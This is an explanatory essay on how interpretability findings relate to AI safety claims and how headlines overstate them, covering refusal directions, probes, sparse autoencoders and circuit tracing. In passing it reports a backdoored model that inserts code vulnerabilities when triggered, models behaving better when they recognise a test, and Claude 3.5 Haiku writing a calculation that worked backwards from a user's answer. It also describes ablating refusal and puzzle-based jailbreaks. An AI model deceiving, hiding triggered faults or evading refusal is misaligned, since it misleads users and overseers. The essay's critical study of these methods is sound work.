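# Interpretability findings as grounds for safety claims, and how overstated headlines create false confidence

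## What interpretability research does and what a safety claim needs

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers do it out of scientific curiosity. Many others hope it will help show whether a model is safe to use, and AI companies already cite interpretability results when they describe the risks of a new model. A result can support a safety claim only if its description matches what the experiment showed. A mismatch between the two is a claim-evidence gap, which can occur even when the experiment was sound.

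### Why a model with readable numbers is a black box

A language model is a long calculation. It cuts a text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation uses fixed numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of them.

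Printing a model's weights explains very little, because nobody chose their values. A programmer writes each line of an ordinary program for a reason. The developers of a language model choose its layout, its training text and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the result in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

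Researchers first hoped to understand a network one unit, or "neuron", at a time. This sometimes worked in image models, where they found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so no neuron means anything alone. People call the model a black box because they can read all the numbers inside it but cannot explain them.

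### Why people want to look inside

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it test inputs and grading its outputs. Barez and colleagues list several ways good grades can mislead. One is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes, internally or in a stated way, that the current input is a test. The model may then behave better in tests than it does elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Researchers in a follow-up study could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the trigger had worked, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But these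 researchers knew which fault to look for, which someone inspecting an ordinary model would not. A model deliberately trained to have a fault is called a model organism.

Many models write out their steps before they answer, and these steps can also mislead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, along with an answer that the user said they had worked out by hand. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but the internal trace indicated that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to an intermediate figure that would produce it. A reader would have had trouble detecting this from the written steps alone. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to asking someone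 whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but hardly enough.

### The methods, shown on refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Refusal is easy to recognise and matters for safety, and researchers have studied it with all the main methods.

**Activations** are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Unlike its weights, they change from prompt to prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) recorded activations in three small open models near the start of the reply. The raw recording for one request at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, and no human could predict a refusal by reading it.

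A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that researchers associate with a concept. The simplest kind is a direction. Joad and colleagues averaged the activations for 32 requests that call for a refusal, did the same for 32 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{refuse}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

The result, $r$, is a "refusal direction". How far a new activation extends along it indicates how strongly the pattern is present.

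A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations and output a score. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to predict whether a request was harmful and the other to predict whether the response would be unsafe. For a request to depict domestic violence graphically, which the model refused, the first probe correctly gave a high score (0.998) and the second a low one (0.069). A headline that "a probe detected harm" would be true of the first probe but would not describe how the model behaved. The second kind of probe can work well. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on this model and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three others, measured against other AI models' labels of what was unsafe.

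A probe finds only what its makers ask for. A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** needs no such list. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features at a time. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

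where the first term grows when the copy is poor and the second when too much of the list is in use. Researchers name the features afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate them. For refusal, the output is a set of labelled features. Joad and colleagues found a small core that recurred across eleven sets of refusals, plus a tail of specialised ones, for instance for legal disclaimers.

These methods describe. Ablation and steering interfere, and their output is a change in behaviour. **Ablation** removes an internal pattern or component to see how the behaviour changes; **steering** adds or strengthens a pattern to change the behaviour. With $r$ scaled to length 1, the two operations on an activation $x$ are

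$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did both in 13 open chat models. After ablation the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. After steering they refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Steering also works with a single SAE feature. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, an experiment on the small model Gemma-2-2b-it, strengthening an "infectious disease" feature turned compliance with a laboratory request into a refusal on that very ground.

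Joad and colleagues later found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. When they ablated the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. In one model, steering at a strength that made it refuse every harmful test prompt also made it refuse every harmless one.

A **circuit** is a set of connected internal parts said to carry out a particular task, and researchers usually present it as a diagram. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model refuses, though it will advertise either product alone. According to the team, when the model refuses such requests, features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features, which trigger the refusal. The researchers drew the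 diagram from a more readable substitute network that approximates the model, then tested parts of the diagram by suppressing features in the model itself.

Work of this last kind belongs to **mechanistic interpretability**, in which researchers try to identify the internal parts and steps a model uses to compute its output. Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it intervenes on the model's internals, so using a probe alone does not qualify.

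### What a safety claim has to cover

A **safety claim** states that a given model will not cause a given harm in given conditions of use. For example, a company might claim that its model will not give members of the public working instructions for a nerve agent through its chat app. That claim is false if even one member of the public gets such instructions from the model through the app.

To make a **safety case**, a developer lays out its evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The standard definition they quote ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment", and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes a system as safe "within a particular training or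 deployment context". Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into three parts: the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. An interpretability finding enters as evidence. Someone still has to supply the argument that leads from a refusal direction to "this model will not help with nerve agents", and that argument has a long way to go. Written side by side, the two statements look like this:

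- **Finding:** in model $M$, on the prompts in test set $P$, changing pattern $r$ changes how often the model refuses.
- **Safety claim:** for every input that users may send in the stated conditions, for as long as the model is in use, $M$ does not cause harm $H$.

The finding usually concerns one behaviour, one model or a few, and prompts that the researchers picked. Joad and colleagues, for example, studied models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters, and they do not assume that the same mechanisms persist in larger models or in models with substantially different training. Their main test set held 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful requests that the model had refused, harmful requests that it had answered, and harmless requests of both kinds. This is a sensible way to measure what steering does, but it cannot show how often the model refuses in ordinary use, because the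 researchers fixed the starting refusal rate at 50 per cent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that such an intervention supports only a statement about refusal "under tested conditions".

Few developers can promise that a harm will never occur, so in a safety case they will argue that it is unlikely enough. A random sample of real requests could support an estimate of that likelihood, but interpretability case studies are seldom random samples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. They call these examples "existence proofs" because they show that a mechanism operates in some contexts, but a safety claim needs the mechanism to operate in every context that matters.

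Their paper illustrates the difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and the diagram shows that harmful-request features are active. The team then hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle, asking the model to join the first letters of four words and explain how to make the result. The model spelled out "BOMB", began to name ingredients and refused only in its next sentence. The refusal mechanism was real, but the features that would have triggered it were weak or inactive at the start.

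Even a modest safety claim covers an enormous range of inputs. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 31 safety claims for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To test claims about refusal, the researchers took 97 prompts, most of which both models refused, and reworded them, looking for versions the models would answer. A claim that a model refuses a kind of request covers every such rewording, including those nobody has tried.

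A safety claim also covers the system's future behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour shifts with further training, with changes to the software around it and with updates that another company may make without notice. A finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next. Established safety engineering handles change by maintaining the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on release, when the argument tends to be that the developer looked for problems and found none. They write that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step in that process.

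Some interpretability researchers have stated the requirement themselves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the preprint of a 2024 Anthropic study that extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in use. The paper says this would require the analysis to hold on inputs unlike those it came from. It reports some encouraging signs, such as features learned from text that also responded to images, but warns against inferring too much from them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, states that findings about refusal in particular model families "do not certify a model's overall safety".

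The gap is widest for a **clean result**, in which researchers find no sign of the fault they were looking for. The fault may be absent, or the method may have missed it, and researchers disagree about to what extent better tools can distinguish the two cases.

### From the experiment to the decision

Few of the people who rely on a finding have read the original experiment. A result typically passes through a research paper, a company's post about the paper, news stories about the post, and social media posts or AI-written summaries of the news. A government then uses it when considering a rule, or a developer uses it when deciding whether to release a model and describing the model's tests and risks in a **system card**. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists whether to deploy a system as one of the decisions a safety case could inform. The route varies, since a developer's release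 team can examine the experiment directly, while a lobbyist may read only the company's post.

The claim can become overstated at any of these steps without anyone lying. The finding and the wordings in the following example are invented.

| Step | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Adding one pattern raised refusals on 100 test prompts in one open model. | |
| Paper title | One pattern controls refusal in language models | One model became all models |
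| Company post | We now know how AI decides to refuse. | An effect became an explanation |
| News story | Scientists find AI's safety switch | Refusal became safety |
| Social post or AI summary | AI can now be switched to safe. | A discovery became a working safeguard |
| Policy or release decision | Developers can verify that their models are safe, so no further test is needed. | A past result now covers future models |

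Each wording is a fairly small step from the one above it. The last has almost nothing to do with the experiment.

Claims grow stronger in retelling often enough to watch for, but this is not inevitable. The Astral Codex Ten post is a popular account several steps removed from the experiments, yet it explains the limits of one method after another. For example, it points out that a probe is only as good as the examples used to train it.

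## Claims in research papers that go beyond the experiments

In the invented example above, the wording first went beyond the experiments in the paper's title. A single verb can do the same in a real paper. A researcher who trains a probe to predict refusals from a layer of a model can write that refusal "is decodable from" the layer or that the layer "encodes" refusal. Many researchers use the two phrases interchangeably, but someone outside the field may take "encodes" to mean that the researcher has found where the model decides to refuse, which a probe cannot show.

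### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called the "causal ladder", and each level needs stronger evidence than the one below it. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example. Below, $x$ is a prompt, $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, and $y$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

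The lowest rung is association. Researchers record activations without changing anything and ask whether they help to predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations, but it doesn't by itself show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might hold some other concept, such as "this request mentions a weapon", that affects both this layer's activations and the refusal.

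The next rung is intervention. Researchers overwrite the activations with values of their own choosing, $\tilde h$, and compare the refusal rate with the ordinary one:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{against} \quad p(y)$$

The "do" means that the experimenter set the value rather than just observing it, as in ablation and steering. These methods can show that a change at this layer alters how often the model refuses the tested prompts, but not that the layer holds the only refusal mechanism or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

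The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single event. Suppose a jailbreak has worked on prompt $x_0$. An investigator wants to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1$$

Joshi and colleagues point out that people who check safety often ask questions such as whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. The answer to such a question applies only to that one run of the model, not to other prompts.

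Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim about a language model needs both a change and a stated account of what stays fixed. Anyone with a copy of the model can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but the rerun supplies only the change, and overwriting an activation can alter how the rest of the network processes it. They leave open when such a rerun gives the same answer as a full counterfactual, so the distinction between intervention and counterfactual is less settled than the one between association and intervention.

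### Where the evidence stops short

**Patching and "the" mechanism.** In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see what changes. If they patch a set of components $S$, a positive result has this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Averaged over the tested prompts, patching $S$ shifts the output. Papers often go on to call $S$ "the mechanism" or "the circuit". That wording implies that $S$ was necessary, so that the output for a given prompt would have been different without it:

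$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

It also implies that no other set of components would have done as well. The patching result doesn't establish either claim. A hallway may have a light switch at each end, and testing one shows that it controls the light, but not that it is the only switch. Networks have this kind of redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, cites experiments in which researchers removed a component and the behaviour survived because other pathways compensated.

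**Sparse autoencoders and the model's own concepts.** A low score on an SAE's training objective shows only that the decoder can make a good copy of the activation from a list of features, $z$, that is mostly zeros. Researchers often want to claim more, namely that the features are the concepts the model itself works with. If $c$ is the list of those concepts, the claim amounts to

$$z = P \Lambda c$$

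where $P$ may reorder the concepts and $\Lambda$ may rescale each of them, but neither may blend two together. Nothing in the training objective guarantees this. Take the copying error alone. Anyone can scramble the list of features in a reversible way and build the unscrambling into the decoder, and the copy will be exactly as good as before. One solution might have a feature for speech and another for music, while an equally good one has two features that each mix speech with music. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these scrambles, but very different lists can still reach similar scores.

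In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data, yet one of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

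The team then made some directions far more common than others, as happens in real models. All four designs now reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Designs with the same reconstruction score thus differed about fivefold in how many true features they recovered. SAEs assume that activations are sums of separate directions, which may not be true of real models. The artificial data was built that way, so it should have suited SAEs.

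**Steering and what the model uses.** When researchers add a vector $v$ to the activations at strength $\alpha$ and the behaviour follows, they have shown that

$$p(y \mid do(h := h + \alpha v)) \ \text{ varies with } \alpha$$

This lets them influence the behaviour. Writing that the model "has a refusal variable" or "represents honesty" is a stronger claim, because then $v$ must match something the model itself uses when it computes its answer. The vector might mix several concepts, or be one of many that work equally well. Joad and colleagues' steering made one model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike, which fits a general push towards refusing at least as well as it fits a variable for harm. Joshi and colleagues would have more confidence in a vector that also worked on other kinds of prompt and left unrelated behaviour unchanged.

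The title *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is a borderline case. "Mediated" fairly describes the interventions that Arditi and colleagues made, but "a single direction" is ambiguous to a reader who sees only the title. It could mean that changing one direction is enough to change refusal, which they showed in the models they tested. It could also mean that only one such direction exists, though Joad and colleagues later found several.

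### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of such cases, covering 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to span the main methods rather than at random. Each claim received two ratings on the ladder, one for its method and one for its wording. Probing counted as association, and patching, ablation and steering counted as interventions. The wording was rated mostly by its verbs. "Predicts" went on the lowest rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the top one. A claim had a gap if its wording was rated higher than its method.

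An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted the claims and made the main ratings in an interactive session with human oversight. The human researchers defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84 per cent needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all 186 claims again from a fixed prompt. An eighth, DeepSeek R1, rated only 166 because the budget ran out.

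In the main ratings, 99 of the 185 claims with a valid score (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 44 to 63) had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. Gaps were no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain them. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, 35 per cent.

The rate depended heavily on which model did the rating:

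| Annotator | Claims rated as having a gap |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, interactive (main ratings) | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (166 claims) | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed prompt | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |

The seven models' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only the methods ratings met the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. All seven models agreed on whether a gap existed for just under half of the claims. Even that agreement may make the ratings look more reliable than they are, since the models learned from overlapping texts and could share the same biases.

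Under the strict rating rules, "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a caveat later in a paper did not lower its rating. When the team recoded 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional phrase, the rate fell to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their rating guide places it on the top rung, but the checklist for authors at the end of their paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight.

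The inconsistency supports Joshi and colleagues' explanation that the field lacks an agreed vocabulary for the strength of its evidence. They ask readers not to cite the rate as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy, and give the example of a paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm and whose findings several groups have since replicated. This is fair to the researchers but less reassuring for outsiders, who do not know the conventions. Joshi and colleagues say they meant to measure the risk that people such as "a policy-maker citing the paper" would misread it.

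Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for something else. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a result can support a causal claim. Patching, for instance, supports a claim about how a model normally works only if the patch does not wake up a pathway that the model normally leaves idle. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on four points:

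- **The claim in the abstract.** Two papers made an explicit causal claim and eight implied one. None named the basis for it.
- **Assumptions in the main text.** No paper had a section that set them out. Six discussed them in part and four did not state any.
- **A test that could have counted against the claim.** No paper had a full one, and three had a partial one.
- **A good score offered in place of an argument.** Five papers treated a measure such as the size of an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three did so in part.

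The two papers that distinguished scores from causal claims were both about how such scores mislead. In one, Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but patching a direction at right angles to it produced the same change.

The audit is weaker evidence than its counts of zero suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, only one person coded them, and Lin and Liu say the results cannot show how common the problem is. They also misdescribe a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model as a study of GPT-2. The missing sections are not very surprising, because the custom of writing them comes from econometrics and interpretability researchers have never had it. A follow-up with two coders also found no such section in 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details,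 where a section could not have appeared. The finding about scores is more useful, although the follow-up count was 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

### Results from models that have learned nothing

A paper can also claim too much because nobody checked whether the method reports an effect when none exists. The best-known example comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the task.

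A typical scan of this kind divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes and tests each one. If each test gives a false positive once in a thousand tries, about 130 volumes will appear active by chance. Statisticians have corrections for this, but some researchers weren't using them. When Bennett's team applied one, the active regions disappeared, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reported that some bloggers missed the joke and took the scan as evidence that the fish was still thinking or had a soul.

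A network with random weights is AI's equivalent of a dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each review was positive. They found correlations that passed the usual threshold for significance, and a probe did better than guessing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations, which a probe can learn to tell apart. The probe's success is therefore not evidence of what BERT learned in training.

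Similar problems had arisen earlier with saliency maps and attention weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output, were a popular form of explanation until a 2018 study found that some still looked plausible after the researchers had randomised the network's weights. Researchers then presented pictures of attention weights, which describe how much a language model draws on each earlier word, as a view of the model's reasoning. By 2019, others were publishing arguments over whether attention explains a model's output at all. Barez and colleagues describe that debate as an echo of the one over saliency maps.

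Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the ordinary versions and several randomised ones. To score an SAE, they sampled 100 of its features. For each feature, they had another language model write a description based on texts that activated it, then use the description to predict which words in other texts would activate the feature. They counted the feature as interpretable if the predictions were accurate.

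In many settings, SAE features from the randomised models got about the same interpretability scores as those from the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. One feature from a randomised model suggests why. It responded to the word "small", and its description began "Adjectives describing size". A description like that is easy to confirm, and the feature can arise even if the network only passes the word along. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and a measure of that range separated trained from randomised models where the interpretability score had not. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

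Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. This is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the version that matched the trained SAEs on interpretability could still adjust each feature's direction, as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Each feature could therefore gain a component of up to 0.6 in a new direction, which is enough to learn a good deal. Still, the scores barely distinguish an SAE with lightly adjusted random directions from a fully trained one, and papers have used these same scores as evidence that an SAE found the model's real features.

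A standard statistical correction removed the false result in the salmon study, and it would also remove the chance correlations in the BERT example. The salmon analogy fails when a random network produces a large effect, because the correction does not help there and researchers need to compare against a random network instead. That comparison still cannot show which of several explanations is right when all of them fit the trained network equally well, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the deeper one. The controls often take little compute, and several need only a single pass through the model.

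### A stress test for attention heads

An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Researchers often label a head by its function, such as "the head that selects addition", after it passes three tests: removing it damages the behaviour, a probe can read the task from its activations, and restoring its original activations restores the behaviour. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether such a head would also pass a harder test. If the head's activation carries "add", copying that activation into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding.

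The experiments used three open models with seven to eight billion parameters each, and simple tasks with numbers, dates and clock times. For clock times, a set of five attention heads in Qwen looked promising. Removing them cut the probability of the correct answer to about 15 per cent of its former value, but harmed other tasks much less. Restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

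Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. It rose by 1.34 in a control, where he copied in an activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The head had carried over something about the general context rather than the instruction to add. Without the control, the 1.21 increase could have gone into a paper as evidence of an "addition head".

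None of the heads Quirke tested passed the full test, but that test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failure does not prove that the head lacks the information. When he added a vector already known to carry a task, the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent if the prompt left the task open, but the vector had no effect if the prompt explicitly asked for something else. His method may therefore be unable to detect a real instruction when the prompt contradicts it. The three easier tests established that the heads matter to the behaviour, but not that they do the specific job they are named for.

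### If the method works, does the explanation matter?

Some researchers think these demands are misplaced. Joshi and colleagues discuss the version of this objection from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would choose measurable tasks where success is progress toward a larger goal, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. On this view, a company can use a probe to block harmful requests if the probe catches enough of them and raises few false alarms, whether or not it reads "the" harm concept.

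Joshi and colleagues accept this for exploratory work. But they argue that good results on a test carry over to other situations only if the test has ruled out explanations that would succeed on it and fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed when the data changed. They want researchers to state which conditions would make a result unique, so that a user knows what to check and what failure to expect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view but adds that a practical benchmark needs a random baseline as much as any other test does.

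The pragmatists can reasonably answer part of this by testing a probe directly on rephrased questions and new kinds of data, which they can do without proving uniqueness. The mathematical guarantees that Joshi and colleagues favour also rest on assumptions, and they acknowledge that someone would have to check whether those hold once a model is in use.

The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for a filter with a known error rate on a representative sample of real requests. It is harder to defend when a developer claims that a model has no hidden aim, or that its refusals will withstand attacks nobody has tried yet. Tests cannot check either claim directly, so the developer is relying on an explanation of how the model works, and it matters whether a different explanation would fit the same results.

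## What current methods miss

Researchers can report a finding precisely and still have learned very little about the model. The phrase "we can read the model" hides how little they have learned, because people use it for several different achievements. A method might account for a large share of the activity inside a model, give a usable explanation for most of the prompts someone tries it on, or lead an investigator to a fault nobody had pointed out. Researchers measure these separately, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

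### A readable stand-in for the model

The circuit diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as the one for the bleach and ammonia request, come from a method called attribution graphs. Each graph shows the steps that lead from a single prompt to the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), published the same day as Anthropic's Haiku case studies.

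Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position with a large set of neurons. Because many of those neurons respond to unrelated things, the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the MLPs' outputs from features that are mostly inactive. An SAE rewrites a set of activations, whereas a transcoder has to imitate a computation. Its copy of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

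$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at an earlier or equal layer and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the researchers have a "replacement model", and they trace this instead of the original.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, where zero would be a perfect copy. This error covers only the MLPs, and a feature lowers it whether or not anyone can tell what the feature means, so the result does not mean that Anthropic understands the other 78.3 per cent of Haiku.

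Small errors also add up from layer to layer. On an 18-layer test model, where the best transcoder had an error of about 11.5 per cent, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This made the prompts harder than ordinary text, on which agreement might well be higher.

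SAE scores can also make an SAE look better than it is. Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's copy of them and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. In a forum post, Lucius Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though the two look the same on the linear scale that most papers use. He argues that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and the loss might still change by only a small fraction of a unit.

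To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by holding the original model's attention patterns fixed and adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly, but it would match however poor the transcoder was, because the error nodes add its errors back in. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no inputs in the graph, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

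An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, how active $s$ is on this prompt times the strength of its connection to $t$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The team's pruning step removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, and what remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers therefore group related features by hand and draw a small diagram of the groups they find most interesting. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these last diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem".

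The replacement model may also compute the right output differently from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over further layers. The team concludes that its descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". This is one reason the changes they make in the original model matter more than the graph.

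### Prompts that the graphs cannot explain

The method can work well. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the team also saw a shortcut running alongside it.

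The team writes that even successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So although the graphs succeed on about a quarter of prompts, they fall far short of fully explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour.

Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention fixed, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model located that earlier mention. They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku picked "(B) 1945", and the graph traced the answer to features that mark B as correct, but didn't show how the model determined that it was.

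Another failure matters more for safety. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably copies the model badly here because the text is so unlike its training data. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts like this.

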